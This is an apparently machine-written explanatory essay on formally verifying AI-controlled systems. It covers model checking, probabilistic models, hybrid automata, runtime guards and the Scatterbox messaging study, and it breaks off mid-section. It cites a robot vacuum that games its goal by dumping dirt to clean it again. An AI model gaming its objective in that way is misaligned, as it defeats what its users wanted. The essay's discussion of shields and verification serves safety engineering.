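# Verifying Intelligent Systems with Formal Models of the AI That Controls Them

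## What formal verification does and what it needs

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove or refute that a model of a system has a precisely stated property. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use it on hardware and software. Researchers have also applied it to physical systems controlled by software and, more recently, to systems controlled by AI, such as a building that runs its own heating, a vehicle or a robot. A proof about such a system needs a formal description of both the AI and the equipment. The vocabulary for both descriptions predates the AI, and a room with a heater can illustrate most of it.

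Testing runs a system on chosen cases, while verification covers every input or every behaviour of the model at once. Wing points out that nobody can work through a very large or infinite set of cases individually. The bugs that testers miss often come from interactions between components. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving vehicle with a path planner, a safety system that brakes hard when the vehicle strays from its path and gets too close to an obstacle, and a steering controller that limits how fast the wheels can turn at low speed. Each is simple to build and sensible in isolation. But on a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit makes the vehicle stray, the safety system slows it down, and the lower speed tightens the steering limit further. The vehicle can end up stuttering in the middle of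 an intersection. A tester would see this only by trying that particular combination of turn, speed and barrier.

A verification tool takes three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ to check. This notation comes from *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016). The tool reports whether the system satisfies the property, and if it doesn't, the tool usually provides a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. When S is a controller, E is mostly the physical model, which covers the equipment and its surroundings.

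All three inputs are human work and can be wrong. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress that a guarantee holds for the model, and for the real system only as far as it behaves like the model. The property must also be worked out separately from the rules inside the controller. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, gave a smart home a set of ethical rules and expected it to evacuate people from a fire at night, but it would not. The rules forbade using a harm as a means to a good, and the lights people needed to find their way out had a small negative value because they use energy. Checking the rules against a separately stated property ("if there is a fire, the house attempts an evacuation") exposes this kind of mistake even when the rules look reasonable.

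### Model checking on three states

Suppose someone checks the heated room every ten minutes and finds it cold, comfortable or hot. These are the room's states, and a transition is a step from one state to the next. With the heater on, a cold room stays cold or becomes comfortable, a comfortable room stays comfortable or becomes hot, and a hot room stays hot. With the heater off, a hot room becomes comfortable, a comfortable room stays comfortable or becomes cold, and a cold room stays cold.

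Two properties seem worth having. The room should never be hot, and whenever it is cold it should eventually become comfortable. Engineers call a "never" property a safety property and an "eventually" property a liveness property. Temporal logic, which is ordinary logic plus operators for time, has a symbol for "always" (□) and one for "eventually" (◇), so the two requirements become:

- □ ¬hot
- □ (cold → ◇ comfortable)

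Model checking automatically examines all behaviours of a model against a property stated in logic. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis independently in France, founded the field with papers in 1981, as their *Turing Lecture* recounts. The procedure is almost trivial for the safety property. It starts from cold, collects every state reachable through transitions, and checks whether hot is among them. Hot is reachable, and the counterexample is the path from cold to comfortable to hot, which the room can follow if the heater stays on.

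The model so far does not specify when the heater is on. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation. A simple policy turns the heater on when the room is cold and off otherwise. The policy acts on the room, the room changes, and the policy responds to the new state, forming a closed loop. Under this policy, the closed loop has no step from comfortable to hot, so a search from cold finds only cold and comfortable, and the safety property holds.

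The liveness property still fails. A cold room with the heater on may stay cold, so the model contains a run in which it stays cold forever. The room might still warm up after any finite part of that run, so the checker has to look for loops to prove a violation. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe the general method, in which the checker translates the *negation* of the property into an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite runs that break the property. It then combines the automaton with the model and searches the resulting graph for a reachable cycle through an accepting state. The property holds if there is no such cycle. Otherwise, the counterexample is the path to the cycle followed by the cycle.

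It takes judgement to decide whether a counterexample shows a fault in the system or in the model. The same survey describes how a team checked the driving software of Alice, the California Institute of Technology's entry in a race for driverless cars. Model checking showed that the software's state did not always change as it should after an emergency-stop command. The team could prove the properties only after assuming, among other things, that the software ran at least once for every command sent. The code did not guarantee this, so a "pause" command followed immediately by "run" could be lost, and the car would not stop. The team changed the code to queue the commands. In the room example, the fault is in the model, which leaves out how unlikely it is that a working heater repeatedly fails to warm the room.

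### Adding probabilities

A Markov decision process (MDP) puts those likelihoods in. In each state something chooses an action, and chance then picks the next state. Formally it consists of a set of states S with an initial state, a set of actions, and a function P that gives, for a state s and an action a available there, the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to each next state s′. With invented numbers, the room looks like this:

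| State | Heater | Next state and its probability |
|---|---|---|
| cold | on | comfortable 0.8, cold 0.2 |
| cold | off | cold 1 |
| comfortable | on | comfortable 0.7, hot 0.3 |
| comfortable | off | comfortable 0.6, cold 0.4 |
| hot | on | hot 1 |
| hot | off | comfortable 1 |

An MDP alone gives no single probability of the room becoming hot, because that depends on the choices. Fixing a policy settles them and leaves a Markov chain, a model in which chance alone picks the next state. For the policy above, one simply keeps the "on" row for cold and the "off" rows for comfortable and hot. If a policy σ itself picks actions at random, with probability σ(a | s) for action a in state s, the chain averages over the rows:

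P^σ(s, s′) = Σₐ σ(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

Properties of such models need a logic that can mention probabilities. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the field to work in the 1980s on randomised algorithms, whose correctness had been hard to establish by other means. The logic now in wide use is PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic. Its central operator, in the notation of *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016), puts a bound on the probability of a set of paths. For the cold room one might demand

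P≥0.99 [ true U≤3 comfortable ]

which reads: with probability at least 0.99, the room becomes comfortable within three steps. (U is "until"; the "true" before it places no condition on the wait.) Under the sensible policy the room is still cold after three steps with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the probability of success is 0.992 and the property holds. With two steps it would be 0.96, and the property would fail. The run that stays cold forever, which sank the liveness property, now has probability zero.

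Now make the policy slightly worse. In a comfortable room it leaves the heater on one time in ten. Averaging the rows, a comfortable room becomes hot with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, stays comfortable with 0.61 and turns cold with 0.36. Let p be the probability of ever becoming hot from comfortable, and q the same from cold. Then

p = 0.03 + 0.61p + 0.36q and q = 0.8p + 0.2q.

The second equation gives q = p, and the first then gives p = 1. A 3% slip in each comfortable period makes overheating certain in the long run. A bound can still hold over a short period. Starting from comfortable, the probability of a hot room is about 0.048 within two steps and 0.068 within three. Probabilistic model checkers solve far larger systems of equations like these.

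Model checkers can also search over policies. For an MDP, they usually compute the highest or lowest probability of an event across all policies. For the room becoming hot, these are 1 and 0, so the owner learns nothing about the policy actually installed. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, shows how the probability of an event depends on the policy, using a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The policy with the best chance of winning collects all the cherries in time with probability 0.77, compared with 0.91 for the policy that is best for collecting cherries.

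The tutorial also shows how strongly the result depends on the numbers in the model. A small error in an estimated probability can matter more than the choice of policy. With a fair die, the best policy wins with probability 0.63. If each face may have any probability within 1/36 of the fair 1/6, the best guaranteed probability of winning drops to 0.43, while the values most favorable to the players raise the probability of winning to 0.80.

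### Continuous motion and reachable sets

Real temperatures do not jump between three values. A differential equation describes continuous change by giving the rate of change at each moment. For a room with its heater off, Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, uses

dx/dt = −0.1x

where x is the temperature, so that a warmer room cools faster. From 20 degrees the solution is x(t) = 20e^(−0.1t), which passes 19 after about half a unit of time and 18 after slightly more than one. With the heater on the equation becomes dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x, and the temperature climbs.

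A thermostat switches between the two equations. Henzinger models it as a hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of discrete modes (here Off and On), an equation for the continuous motion in each mode, and conditions for switching. The heater may come on once the temperature is below 19 and must come on by the time it falls to 18. It may go off above 21 and must be off by 22. The model uses these ranges because the exact switching points may be unknown, and a proof about the automaton holds for any thermostat that switches within them.

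The reachable set is the set of all states that a system can get into from given starting states. Starting at 20 degrees with the heater off, this room can reach every temperature from 18 to 22 degrees and no others. A requirement such as the one in *HyLTL* (2013), that a room stay between 15 and 25 degrees, holds because the reachable set lies inside the permitted range. Checking the safety of a continuous system nearly always means making this kind of comparison.

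The calculation also has to account for delays between a signal and its effect. *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) verifies a monitor that has to keep the water in a tank between 1 and 12 inches. The level rises by 1 inch a second when the pump is on and falls by 2 inches a second when it is off, and the pump responds two seconds after a signal. The monitor signals "off" at 10 inches and "on" at 5. The water rises to 12 inches before the pump turns off and falls to 1 inch before it turns on again, so the level reaches both limits but stays within the required range.

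### Over-approximation

The tank's reachable set is easy to compute because the tank has only one variable, its level, which changes at constant rates. In general, the reachable set cannot be computed exactly. Alur and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide reachability for every hybrid system, even when every variable changes at a constant rate within each mode. According to *Bounded epsilon-Reach Set Computation* (Kim, 2012), exact computation is possible only for classes of systems with fairly simple dynamics. These classes exclude systems described by the linear differential equations that control engineers use every day.

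Over-approximation avoids this problem by using a model that includes every real behaviour and possibly some unreal ones. Suppose the engineer knows only that the pump responds within two and a half seconds. The model then has to allow levels from 0 to 12.5 inches, and the checker reports a violation of the 1-to-12 requirement. If the real pump always takes exactly two seconds, this is a false alarm. But a real violation cannot go undetected, because the model includes every real behaviour. If the water never rises above 13 inches in the model, it never does in the real tank. If the engineer had instead assumed a delay of one second, the checker would have "proved" that the water never passes 11 inches, while the real tank fills to 12.

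If a model allows everything the real system can do and more, a proof that something never happens in the model also holds for the real system. A proof that something *can* happen may not hold, because the behaviour may be one that only the model allows. When the check finds a counterexample, the engineer determines whether the real system could follow it and, if not, tightens the model and runs the check again. Whether this stays manageable depends on how loose the model is. Seshia and colleagues expect that for a vehicle in rush-hour traffic, a model that allows everything other road users might do would produce so many spurious bug reports that it would be useless in practice.

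### State explosion

Model checking has to account for every state of a system, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give a minimal example. One traffic light has two states, red and green. Two lights have four states between them, including one where both are green, because each state of one light can occur with each state of the other. In general, a state of the combined system specifies the state of every component, so n components with k states each have up to kⁿ combined states.

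Ten two-state components give 1,024 states, which Tripakis (2019), in *State explosion*, calls easy for a modern model checker. Counted the same way, the innermost cache of a single core in an ordinary processor has about 2 to the power of 512,000 states, a number more than 150,000 digits long. The orchard game of Volk and colleagues has 90 states with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each, and about 22,500 with the full four kinds, four pieces of each, and a longer walk for the raven. Long properties also make checking harder, because the automaton for a temporal-logic formula can grow exponentially with the formula's length.

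Researchers have worked for decades to contain this problem. Many models are regular enough for a checker to store them as a compressed diagram instead of a list. For example, the full orchard game's roughly 45,000 transitions fit into a diagram with 946 nodes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a check of the Bluetooth protocol on models with more than 10¹⁰ states. Such compression depends on regularity, which human-designed protocols tend to have but a trained neural network may lack.

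A closed loop combines components, so its states multiply in the same way. The thermostat policy above adds no states because it responds only to the room's current state. A controller that uses the last ten readings of the same three-state room can require up to 3¹⁰ (59,049) states.

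## Why a model of the physical system is not enough

The heated room was easy to verify partly because its policy fitted into one line: heater on when the room is cold, off otherwise. An engineer who wants to verify a building run by AI may have equally good figures for the rooms and heaters, but usually nobody has written such a line for the AI. The argument that somebody has to write one goes like this:

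1. What a closed loop does depends on how observations become actions.
2. In a system that learns or reasons, neither the physics nor the surrounding software fixes that rule.
3. If the model allows every possible action instead, many properties remain undecided.
4. So a verdict on those properties needs a description of the AI.

*A survey on verification strategies for intelligent transportation systems* (Schmidtke, 2018) found that most existing methods simplify or leave out the system's intelligence, the continuous physical world, or both. It concluded that verification has to include models of the systems as well as "models of the intelligence operating them."

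The heated room shows that the policy matters even when the physical model stays the same. If we keep the room's table of probabilities but reverse the policy, so that the heater is off when the room is cold and on otherwise, a cold room stays cold forever. A comfortable room is certain to overheat eventually, and then it stays hot. Under the original policy, a room that started cold never became hot.

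Wing writes the verification task as

E, M ⊨ P

where M is the thing to verify, P is the property, E is the environment and ⊨ means "satisfies". For a self-driving car, M is the whole car and E contains the traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings. The car's neural network is then somewhere inside M, and Wing allows that it may be a black box there. This is convenient notation, but it hides the difficulty, because a tool cannot work out what M does while part of M is blank. It helps to give the AI its own letter, A, and write E, M, A ⊨ P, with M now standing only for the conventional software. An engineer with a good physical model and the source code has E and M.

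### Three controllers for one building

Schmidtke compares three ways to control a building's heating and ventilation. In the oldest, an analogue circuit turns a temperature reading directly into a heater setting. The control rule is built into the circuit, and a linear equation describes it if the controller is simple. A cyber-physical system, which combines software with physical equipment, adds a program whose internal state affects how the equipment reacts to a reading. The program's rule is longer, but programmers wrote it, and a verifier can translate their code into an automaton like the thermostat's.

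A context-aware building works from the administrators' description of desirable conditions and from what it detects about the people inside, rather than from a fixed rule. Office work needs plenty of light, but when the system detects that a presentation is about to start in a meeting room, it lowers the shades and makes the room darker than it would otherwise allow. If two people with conflicting preferences share the room, the system has to arbitrate. Administrators and ordinary users can add rules after installation, so the running system may differ from the one that was verified. All of these controllers could operate the same heaters in the same rooms, and the equations for the rooms would be identical.

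Schmidtke's building reasons from rules that a person can read, but learned controllers usually do not. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) describes two versions of an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The traditional version predicts the motion of both cars over a short period and uses the prediction to choose a command. This requires a known model of the cars, so anyone who has that model and the controller's objective can calculate the command. The other version uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions in a simulated environment and adjusts its policy according to the results. Its designers choose the training method and the reward, but the training produces the rule that determines the commands.

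One comparison covered eight physical systems, including a wind turbine, a chemical reactor and a rocket landing, each with a traditional and a learned controller. The diagrams of the learned versions had 141.5 core blocks on average, against 116.5 for the traditional ones, though the lane-keeping system had 86 in its learned version and 219 in its traditional one. With so few systems, the average is weak evidence. Block counts also matter little here, because engineers can retrain a network and change its policy without changing any blocks. In one experiment, Yusuf and Gaaloul controlled the same steam condenser with policies from four different training algorithms. The condenser's physical model and its pressure requirement stayed the same, so an engineer could not have used either to tell which of the four policies was installed.

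### A vent and a 30% limit

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters that the controller's rule is unknown. Suppose the controller opens or closes a vent each minute. In any minute, the room has a 10% chance of leaving its safe temperature range if the vent is open and a 2% chance if it is closed, whatever happened earlier. The owner wants the risk over ten minutes to be at most 30%.

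If the controller opens the vent at random with probability p each minute, the risk in one minute is

r = 0.10p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.08p

and the risk over ten minutes is 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰.

| How often the vent is open | Risk in one minute | Risk over ten minutes | 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 2% | 18.3% | met |
| one minute in ten, at random | 2.8% | 24.7% | met |
| one minute in two, at random | 6% | 46.1% | exceeded |
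| always | 10% | 65.1% | exceeded |

Every minute carries a risk of at least 2% and at most 10%, so the total risk is between 18.3% and 65.1% whatever the controller does. The physical model can supply only this range, which doesn't show whether the system meets the 30% limit. Better measurements of the room would not help much. Even if the engineer knew the 2% and the 10% to six decimal places, the range would still run from about 18% to about 65%, because its width comes from not knowing the controller's rule.

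Whether a limit is met doesn't always depend on the controller's rule. Every controller meets a limit of 70%, and no controller meets a limit of 15%. In diagnosing why AI agents fail, *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors* (2025) similarly separates agent errors, where the policy is wrong, from environment errors, where the surroundings make success infeasible even for an ideal agent. An owner who insists on 15% has the second kind of problem and should spend the money on the building. The argument therefore applies only to properties that some possible controllers satisfy and others violate. These include most properties that would lead someone to choose a controller carefully.

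The description of the AI can be crude. If the AI opens the vent at random, the risk stays within the 30% limit as long as the vent opens in fewer than about 18.8% of minutes. At 20% of minutes, the risk is 30.7%. Alternatively, the engineer might prove that the AI never opens the vent more than once in any ten minutes. The risk is then at most 25.0%, and the engineer doesn't need to know why or when the AI opens it. Proving a limit of two openings would not be enough, because the risk would be 31.1%.

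The average rate at which an AI opens a vent can mislead, because a real controller responds to what it senses, so its openings are likely to cluster. Over a year, an AI might open the vent in one minute out of ten, but almost always on hot afternoons. There would then be ten-minute periods when the vent is open throughout, and the risk in those periods is 65.1%, not 24.7%. If the owner's limit applies to every ten-minute period, this AI fails. A model of the AI therefore has to describe how its actions depend on what it senses, not just how often it acts.

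### What counts as a model of the AI

Three other things are easy to confuse with a model of the AI, partly because people call some of them "the model" too.

Many AI systems keep their own model of the world, such as a map of nearby objects or a forecast of the temperature. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that designers make this model explicit, as a record of objects, relations and constraints that other software can query, which would make the system easier to analyse. But the model does not determine what the AI does. Two controllers can share the forecast that a room will be too warm in five minutes, and one may open the vent while the other waits. The model may also be wrong. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) suggests that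 where designers know little about the real environment, it may be practical to verify that a system acts correctly given what it knows. Such a proof covers the AI's decisions but not the accuracy of its model.

A specification states what ought to happen, but a sentence like "The vent opens at most once in ten minutes" can be either a requirement or a description. If an engineer takes this requirement from the manual and uses it as the model of the AI, the resulting proof shows only that the building is safe if the AI obeys the manual. The requirement itself can also be bad. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has to pick up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. A perfect description of the robot's policy would correctly predict this behavior, but neither the description nor a proof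 could repair the requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

A simulator imitates the physical system and usually runs the real AI inside it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes techniques that treat the system as a black box in a simulated environment and search for disturbances that make it fail. Yusuf and Gaaloul used one such tool, S-TaLiRo, which generates an input signal, simulates the system, checks the result against a temporal-logic formula and then looks for a signal that comes closer to violating the formula. They allowed it up to 300 attempts in each of 30 runs. Any violation it finds gives the engineer a concrete failure to study, but the search can miss violations, so a simulator cannot replace a description that a verifier can analyse.

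The distinction between a requirement, a model of the environment and a test also matters when AI agents write the software. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes an agent that revises a program until an evaluator accepts it. The program can still fail in use if the requirements do not capture what people wanted or if the environment model does not match the world. More revision does not fix either problem, because the requirements and the environment model are inputs to the process.

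### Objections

#### The weights already describe the AI

A trained network's weights determine its output for every input, so if the network is small and the engineer has the weights, they can serve as the model of the AI without further description. Schmidtke makes the related point that a trained classifier, seen from outside, is no different from a system that an engineer designed, and in theory the same techniques apply. The difficulty is complexity, since nothing in the training process favors a design that people can read.

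The closed loop makes this worse. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (2025), which deals with AI in mobile phone networks, notes that each decision of a learned agent becomes an input to the next, and that verification complexity grows exponentially with the number of time steps. State explosion thus occurs over time as well as over components. A controller that opens or closes the vent each minute has 1,024 possible sequences of actions in ten minutes and about 10¹⁸ in an hour. A tool can often analyze many sequences together, but it has to determine which ones can be grouped.

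The weights may also be an incomplete description of the AI. They don't include the software that prepares the sensor readings, the rules that users have added, or any random choice among the network's outputs. If the system keeps learning, they soon go out of date. A building's owner who rents the AI as an online service may never see them. These problems don't weaken the four-step argument, because the objection still relies on giving the verifier a description of the AI. The weights are an exact description, but they are often unwieldy and sometimes unavailable.

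#### Only the whole system needs a specification

The paper by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry seems at first to contradict this section's argument. It lists five challenges for verified AI: modelling the environment, writing specifications, modelling systems that learn, building fast enough tools, and designing systems that are correct from the start. For the second challenge, they suggest specifying how the whole system should behave, and write that formally specifying the learned component's behaviour "may be unnecessary". For example, nobody knows how to state formally what a module that distinguishes humans from other objects should do. It is much easier to require that a car keep a minimum distance from every object, and this requirement mentions no learned component.

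This argument is persuasive about specifications. The 30% limit on the vent is a requirement of this kind, since it concerns the room, not the AI. But although the engineer knew exactly what to check, the physical model could not determine whether the limit held, because it did not describe the controller.

Seshia and colleagues propose to do without a formal statement of what a learned component *should* do, but they still want one of what it does. They list modelling systems that learn as a separate challenge, and they call for methods that turn a learned component into a simpler formal object that includes its uncertainty and that verification tools can handle. They also want to trace a failure of the whole system back to the component responsible, which would be difficult without a model of that component.

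Ten years later, Zheng and colleagues make a similar case for systems that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many newer robots. They argue for assuring the system as a whole and doubt that it is feasible to verify such large models directly. They propose contracts instead of a full description. A contract lists the conditions under which a component should work, such as the quality of its sensors, and the properties that its outputs should then have. They add that a contract is not a guarantee by itself. I would put the vent's "at most once in ten minutes" in this category. It is a specification until somebody has evidence that the AI keeps to it, and then it becomes a partial model of the AI.

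#### Testing is enough

Testing may well be enough for the 30% limit. A few hundred ten-minute runs would probably distinguish a risk of 24.7% from one above 30%, and would take only days. Testing gets harder as the permitted risk gets smaller.

If a system has probability p of failing in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that such a result leaves possible at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore bound the rate near 1%. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, reports that standards require a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour for aircraft. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. It would take about 340 years at his figure for rockets, 10⁻⁶, and about three and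 a half years for ordinary software where one failure in 10,000 hours is acceptable.

A fleet can accumulate hours faster, but only if all its members run the same system. Sifakis notes that aircraft makers may not modify a certified design, so they stockpile enough microprocessors for 50 years of production, whereas Tesla updates its cars' software every month. An update can change the policy, and trials of the old policy then provide little evidence about the new one. About four million vehicles would have to run day and night to demonstrate the aircraft rate within a month.

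The bound also holds only for the conditions tested, so trials in spring do not bound the failure rate in a heatwave. Wing makes the corresponding assumption explicit for learned models by writing D, M ⊨ P, where D stands for the data, including data the model has not yet received. Wing also asks how anyone can trust a description of data that nobody has seen. Good benchmark scores do not answer this question, and Zheng and colleagues point out that such scores do not even establish that the system around the tested model behaves correctly.

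Tests are more useful if they record what the AI does as well as whether the room fails. Suppose the tests show that the AI opens the vent at random half the time, which gave a risk of 46.1%. The owner then improves the insulation and halves both of the room's risks, to 5% and 1% a minute. The engineer can combine the old policy with the new physical model and calculate a risk of 26.3%, which meets the limit, before anyone tests the improved room. This works only if the AI behaves the same way in the improved room. An AI that reacts to temperature might not, so the engineer would want to know its rule in more detail than "half the time".

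#### Treat the AI as arbitrary and guard it

The last objection, and I think the best, is that the designer can limit what the AI is able to do instead of finding out what it does. Suppose a small piece of software blocks the vent from opening if it has been open at any time in the previous nine minutes. Then no AI, however bad, can open it more than once in any ten minutes, and the risk is at most 25.0%, which meets the 30% limit without any model of the AI. Zheng and colleagues describe the principle as a separation of capability from authority, in which a powerful component proposes actions and verified software decides whether they take effect. Engineers call such software a shield when it blocks or replaces unsafe actions.

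This changes the system the argument applies to rather than refuting the argument. The surrounding software now fixes enough of the rule to determine whether this property holds, as it already did in the older building controllers. When a guard can enforce a property, using one will often take less work than analysing a neural network. But the guard must be able to detect when it should act. The state of a vent is easy to observe, but Zheng and colleagues note that some properties depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, and that others take too long to evaluate while the system is running.

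The guard also doesn't show whether the building will work well. If the AI requests vent openings at random in half of all minutes, the guard refuses about 82% of them. If the AI requests them in one minute out of ten, the guard refuses about 47%. Both buildings meet the 30% limit, but an owner might want to know which one they are buying. The room may also need fresh air, so that the vent has to open at least once an hour. A guard that only refuses openings doesn't help if the AI never requests one. Either someone has to show that the AI will request an opening, or the designer has to make the guard open the vent itself when an hour is nearly up, which gives the guard that part of the AI's job.

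## How pervasive computing systems were verified

A pervasive computing system is a network of sensors, devices and software that is spread through everyday surroundings and adapts to its users' situation, such as the context-aware building that lowers its shades for a presentation. Engineers call this situation the context, which can include a user's location, activity or role. Researchers were verifying such systems long before neural networks controlled them, and already had to account for moving devices and sensor errors. They also described decision-making more often than one might expect, though usually as a handwritten rule or small automaton.

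### Devices that move between places

According to Schmidtke, the usual strategy was to treat a pervasive system as an extended computer network. The ambient calculus, which Luca Cardelli and Andrew Gordon introduced in 1998, suits this approach because it describes programs that move. An ambient is a named place with a boundary, such as a building, a room or a phone, and it can contain programs and other ambients. The notation n[P] means that ambient n contains P, and a vertical bar separates things that sit side by side. The instruction "in m" moves the surrounding ambient into a neighbour called m, and "out m" moves it out of m.

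Suppose a phone leaves an office and enters a meeting room that contains a projector:

building[ office[ phone[ out office. in meeting ] ] | meeting[ projector[ ] ] ]

→ building[ office[ ] | phone[ in meeting ] | meeting[ projector[ ] ] ]

→ building[ office[ ] | meeting[ phone[ ] | projector[ ] ] ]

A related logic adds an operator for "somewhere" to the usual operators for time, so a checker can decide whether a phone and a projector ever share a room. In this example, they do after two moves. Robin Milner's bigraphs use the same nesting of places and add a second graph for connections, so a phone can stay linked to a printer after leaving the printer's room.

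In both formalisms, each place lies directly inside exactly one other, so the locations form a tree, but physical space often doesn't fit into one. A Bluetooth receiver on the wall between the office and the meeting room detects phones on both sides, so its range overlaps both rooms without containing either. The tree also has no distances, so a move to the next room and a move across the building each take one step. Schmidtke objects that a tree requires a clear partition of space, which is hard to reconcile with uncertain sensors. Schmidtke and Woo, in *Towards Ontology-Based Formal Verification Methods for Context Aware Systems*, likewise consider the existing methods for mobile systems less than ideal for pervasive computing, because they cover mainly tree-based models of location. To keep the tree, an engineer can let the modeled receiver report either room whenever a phone is near the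 wall. This over-approximates the real sensor, so safety proofs still carry over, but verification may raise some false alarms.

In this approach, the designer writes the system's decisions into its program. The phone in the example goes to the meeting room because its program consists of the two instructions "out office" and "in meeting". A designer can write a more elaborate program with choices, but the calculus does not help determine what program a learned controller follows.

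### Models that start from sensor readings

A tree of rooms has no natural place for a light level of 420 lux. Boytsov (2013), in *Situation Awareness in Pervasive Computing Systems*, presents a geometric model for such readings, part of it developed with Arkady Zaslavsky. Each sensor is an axis, so the readings at any moment are a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are sensors. A situation, such as "the working conditions are acceptable", is a function that assigns a confidence to each point:

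S(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · cᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the reading of sensor i, cᵢ is what that reading contributes, and wᵢ is the sensor's weight. The system concludes that the situation holds if the confidence reaches a threshold. Boytsov's smart office uses a threshold of 0.7, weights of 0.5 and these contributions:

| Reading | "Conditions acceptable" | "Light malfunctions" |
|---|---|---|
| light below 350 lux | 0 | 1 |
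| light from 350 to below 500 lux | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| light of 500 lux or more | 1 | 0 |
| noise level up to 40 | 1 | not used |
| noise level above 40, up to 50 | 0.7 | not used |
| noise level above 50, up to 60 | 0.3 | not used |
| noise level above 60 | 0 | not used |
| light switch on | not used | 1 |
| light switch off | not used | 0 |

The two situations should never hold together, because a lamp that fails to light the desk makes the conditions unacceptable. To check this for every possible reading, Boytsov divides the space of readings into 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 boxes, where the confidences are constant within each box. The confidence that both situations hold is the lower of the two confidences, so the definitions are consistent if no box gives both situations a confidence of at least 0.7.

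The system can draw contradictory conclusions from the same sensor readings. If the light is between 350 and 500 lux, the noise level is at most 40 and the switch is on, its confidence is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 both that conditions are fine and that the lamp is broken. It would therefore conclude both in a quiet office with a slightly dim lamp. A threshold of 0.8 removes the contradiction, but the system then reaches neither conclusion.

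Boytsov reduces several other relations between situations to the same search. For example, "driving" should imply "in the car", so there should be no point where someone is driving but not in the car. The number of boxes is the product of each sensor's number of intervals, so the method needs a lot of computation when there are many sensors. Ten sensors with four intervals each give about a million boxes.

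This check covers only the part of the AI model that turns readings into situations. It leaves out what the system then does, and Boytsov excludes relations that involve timing or sequence. Because the check also has no physical model, a contradiction may occur only at readings that the office never produces, so somebody has to judge whether it matters.

*A constraint-based language for modelling intelligent environments* (Gallardo et al., 2017) adds the missing continuous change. In its language, Hy-tccp, a designer writes the software as agents that run in parallel and share information about the building. The language translates into hybrid automata like the thermostat in Henzinger's example. An analysis cannot list every possible temperature, so it keeps a convex polyhedron, a region with flat sides and no dents, that contains all the values the quantities may have reached. If a room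 starts between 18 and 20 degrees, warms by at most 1 degree a minute, and must leave its current mode by the time it reaches 22 degrees, one step of the analysis covers every possible waiting time and gives the range from 18 to 22.

Working with ranges makes decisions harder to describe. If an agent acts only below 19 degrees and the range includes temperatures on both sides of that threshold, the analysis has to follow both the case where the agent acts and the case where it doesn't. Hy-tccp has a rule for agents that may or may not be able to act. It also treats two agents as inconsistent if they change the same quantity at the same moment, which would detect one program heating a room while another cools it.

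Schmidtke finds that the reasoning in both approaches is no more expressive than an automaton, and that the system's intelligence plays no prominent role in either. This matters little for a thermostat, but the designer of a building system that balances several people's preferences would have to work out the resulting behaviour first and then write it down as modes and switching conditions.

### Scatterbox

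Scatterbox forwards e-mail to its users' phones when it seems important enough to interrupt them. Konur, Fisher and colleagues (2014) analysed the system with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, in *Formal verification of a pervasive messaging system*. Their study is unusually informative because people at a university were already using Scatterbox and the model includes the system's mistaken beliefs.

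Scatterbox estimates how interruptible the user is and how important the message is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies the two estimates and forwards the message if the product reaches a threshold. In the paper's example, a student called Bob is in a meeting with his supervisor and has an interruptibility of 0.3. He receives a joke with importance 0.1, an urgent message from his wife with importance 0.9, and a reply about a paper deadline with importance 0.6. The products are 0.03, 0.27 and 0.18, so with a threshold of 0.2, Scatterbox forwards only his wife's message and keeps the others until his situation changes.

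#### The model

The PRISM model consists of modules that run in parallel. One describes the user, who is always in one of eleven contexts, such as home, office, lecture, lunch or "unknown". The user can move from any context to any other, but stays in each for a time that Konur and colleagues took from records of real use, such as an hour for a meeting or at least half an hour for lunch. Each context has a true interruptibility, called intr, which ranges from 0.2 in a lecture to 0.9 at home. Another module contains the user's calendar, and a third produces e-mails of any level of importance.

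Scatterbox cannot observe intr directly and must infer it from Bluetooth sensors and the calendar, so the model has a separate variable, B_intr, for the system's belief about intr. If the sensors identify the context with A percent accuracy, B_intr equals intr with probability A/100, and the remaining probability is divided among the other values. The model treats the importance of a message and the calendar entry in the same way.

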